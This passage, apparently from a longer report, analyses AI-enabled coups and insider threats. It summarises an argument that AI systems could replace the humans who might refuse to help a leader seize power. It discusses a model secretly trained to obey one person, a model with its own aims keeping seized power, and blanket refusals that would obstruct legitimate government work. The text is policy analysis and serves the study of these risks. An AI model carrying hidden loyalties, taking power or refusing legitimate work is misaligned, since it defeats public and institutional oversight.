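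Ordinary physical security produced much of the evidence. Staff found the device, and OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The camera allegedly recorded Alfozan looking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it also used its own models to work out where the device had come from. Alfozan had no authority to enter that room, but the footage suggests he could get in, so a lock might have helped more than another detector. The productivity agent could also have withheld the locations of executive meetings from people who weren't invited.

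### Leaders who no longer need anyone's help

A company can fire an administrator and the police can arrest an engineer, but a chief executive or head of government may be in charge of the people who would have to fire or arrest them. The need for help from people who can refuse has often restrained such leaders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that AI could remove this restraint. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview. In outline, it runs as follows:

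1. A leader who wants to seize power illegitimately needs many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. Those people can refuse or warn others, which stops some attempts and deters more.
3. AI systems will become able to do these people's work.
4. Leaders will be able to put AI systems in their jobs.
5. The systems will obey the leader, or whoever secretly trained them to be loyal.
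6. So a very small group could seize power without the people who might have stopped it.

History supports the first two premises. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But soldiers have carried out many successful coups, and the state security officers who wrote a manual on using Claude seem not to have objected to their work. The need for human cooperation is an unreliable safeguard, but the argument requires only that it sometimes changes the outcome.

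A plot doesn't need AI to replace everybody involved. Suppose it requires N people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.99^N, which is about 0.7% for 500 people, 61% for 50, and 95% for five. Real refusals aren't independent, because one officer's refusal encourages others and a leader chooses loyal people first. The calculation still shows why replacing most of the staff could be nearly as dangerous as replacing all of them.

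The third premise is already partly true of office work. The consultant in Mali used Claude in place of a software team to build a surveillance platform, so the engineers he would otherwise have hired had no chance to object. The premise is much less true of physical force. Seizing a parliament and arresting its members would still take people, unless a government had large numbers of capable military robots.

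The fourth premise doesn't require a plot. A ministry might automate one department at a time to save money, and a later leader would inherit a government with few people left who could refuse orders. However, legislatures can block purchases, and courts, rival agencies and opposition parties can use AI too. A leader gains much less if opponents have similar systems. This is why Davidson and colleagues also worry about a few people having exclusive access to the strongest models, and recommend sharing those models with several parties and buying AI for critical government work from independent providers. But each additional organization with access to a dangerous model is another place where an ordinary insider could misuse it.

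Current models refuse some orders, so the fifth premise depends on who controls their training. A leader with that control could remove the refusals. A developer's employee could, in theory, train a model to behave normally until a particular person gave it an order, and customers would have no obvious way to notice. The leader would also be taking a risk, because with few humans left to check the AI, a model with aims of its own might keep the power it had seized. That might deter a careful leader, but a reckless one would go ahead, and the public would lose whether the leader or the model ended up in power.

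No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the argument is a forecast, and its later premises are the least certain. But current AI can already remove a human check on a smaller scale. A chief executive who wanted to read a critic's messages used to have to ask an administrator, who might have objected. If the company gives the executive an agent that can search every mailbox, the executive no longer has to ask anyone. A board could reasonably keep a human in charge of these searches even if the agent is faster.

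### Auditors and whistleblowers

Anyone who checks on a leader must be hard for that leader to replace. A company could require an independent director's approval before anyone searches employees' conversations, and a government could require a judge's. An outside auditor should report to the board or a regulator as well as to management, and the contract should bar management from canceling the audit because it dislikes the findings. Even so, auditors often depend on the company for payment and access, and they can examine only the systems they know about.

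Outsiders often learn from staff about incidents that a company doesn't disclose. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident involving its AI agents (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, while OpenAI says the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence doesn't show who is right.

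Protecting whistleblowers is difficult because an employee who sends internal documents to an outsider may be stealing secrets or reporting a danger, and the file transfer could look identical in the logs. If management decides whether it was theft or whistleblowing, employees with evidence against management have good reason to stay quiet. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. A protected channel to outside auditors would partly address this, but a few people would use it to settle scores or pass on secrets, so someone independent would have to assess each report.

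### When the customer is a government

Another remedy is to train models to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including executives and the developer itself. This would restore some of the resistance that disappears when AI replaces people. The refusal has to cover small tasks as well as large ones, because a leader can divide a purge of the civil service into a list of names, a set of letters and a change to the payroll. A model that sees only the payroll change can't tell what the change is for. If it refuses whenever it is unsure, it will also obstruct much legitimate government work. Refusals also do little if the leader can use a copy of the model that doesn't refuse, or another provider's model. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead.

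"Unlawful" is also the wrong test in some countries, because the government may have legalized spying on dissidents. Models that refuse only illegal requests will give the most help to the most repressive governments. But if models refuse whatever the provider considers illegitimate, a private company gains a veto over elected officials, and its chief executive will need oversight too.

A narrower test is whether an order would stop other institutions from correcting it later. Under this test, models could refuse to help anyone cancel a required election, detain legislators to prevent a vote, hide records from a court or build secret loyalties into another model. Ordinary policy would be left to governments, including policies the provider dislikes. The test does not settle some cases, such as when two rivals each claim to have won an election and accuse the other of a coup. The model could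 refuse to help either rival use force until a court ruled, but that would favor whoever already controlled the army.

Governments also regulate the companies that would have to refuse them. The US Commerce Department, which restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June, could presumably pressure a provider that refused a government request. The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues propose has a similar problem. It would keep a company's defenses secret from its own staff but describe them to officials, some of whom might want to get past those defenses. Sending copies to a legislative committee or a court-appointed inspector, as well as to the regulator, would make it harder for one official to misuse the annex unnoticed but would increase the risk of a leak.

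A provider that finds a government misusing its service can cut off access, but this works only while the government depends on the provider. Mali's intelligence service no longer depended on Anthropic when the company closed the consultant's account.
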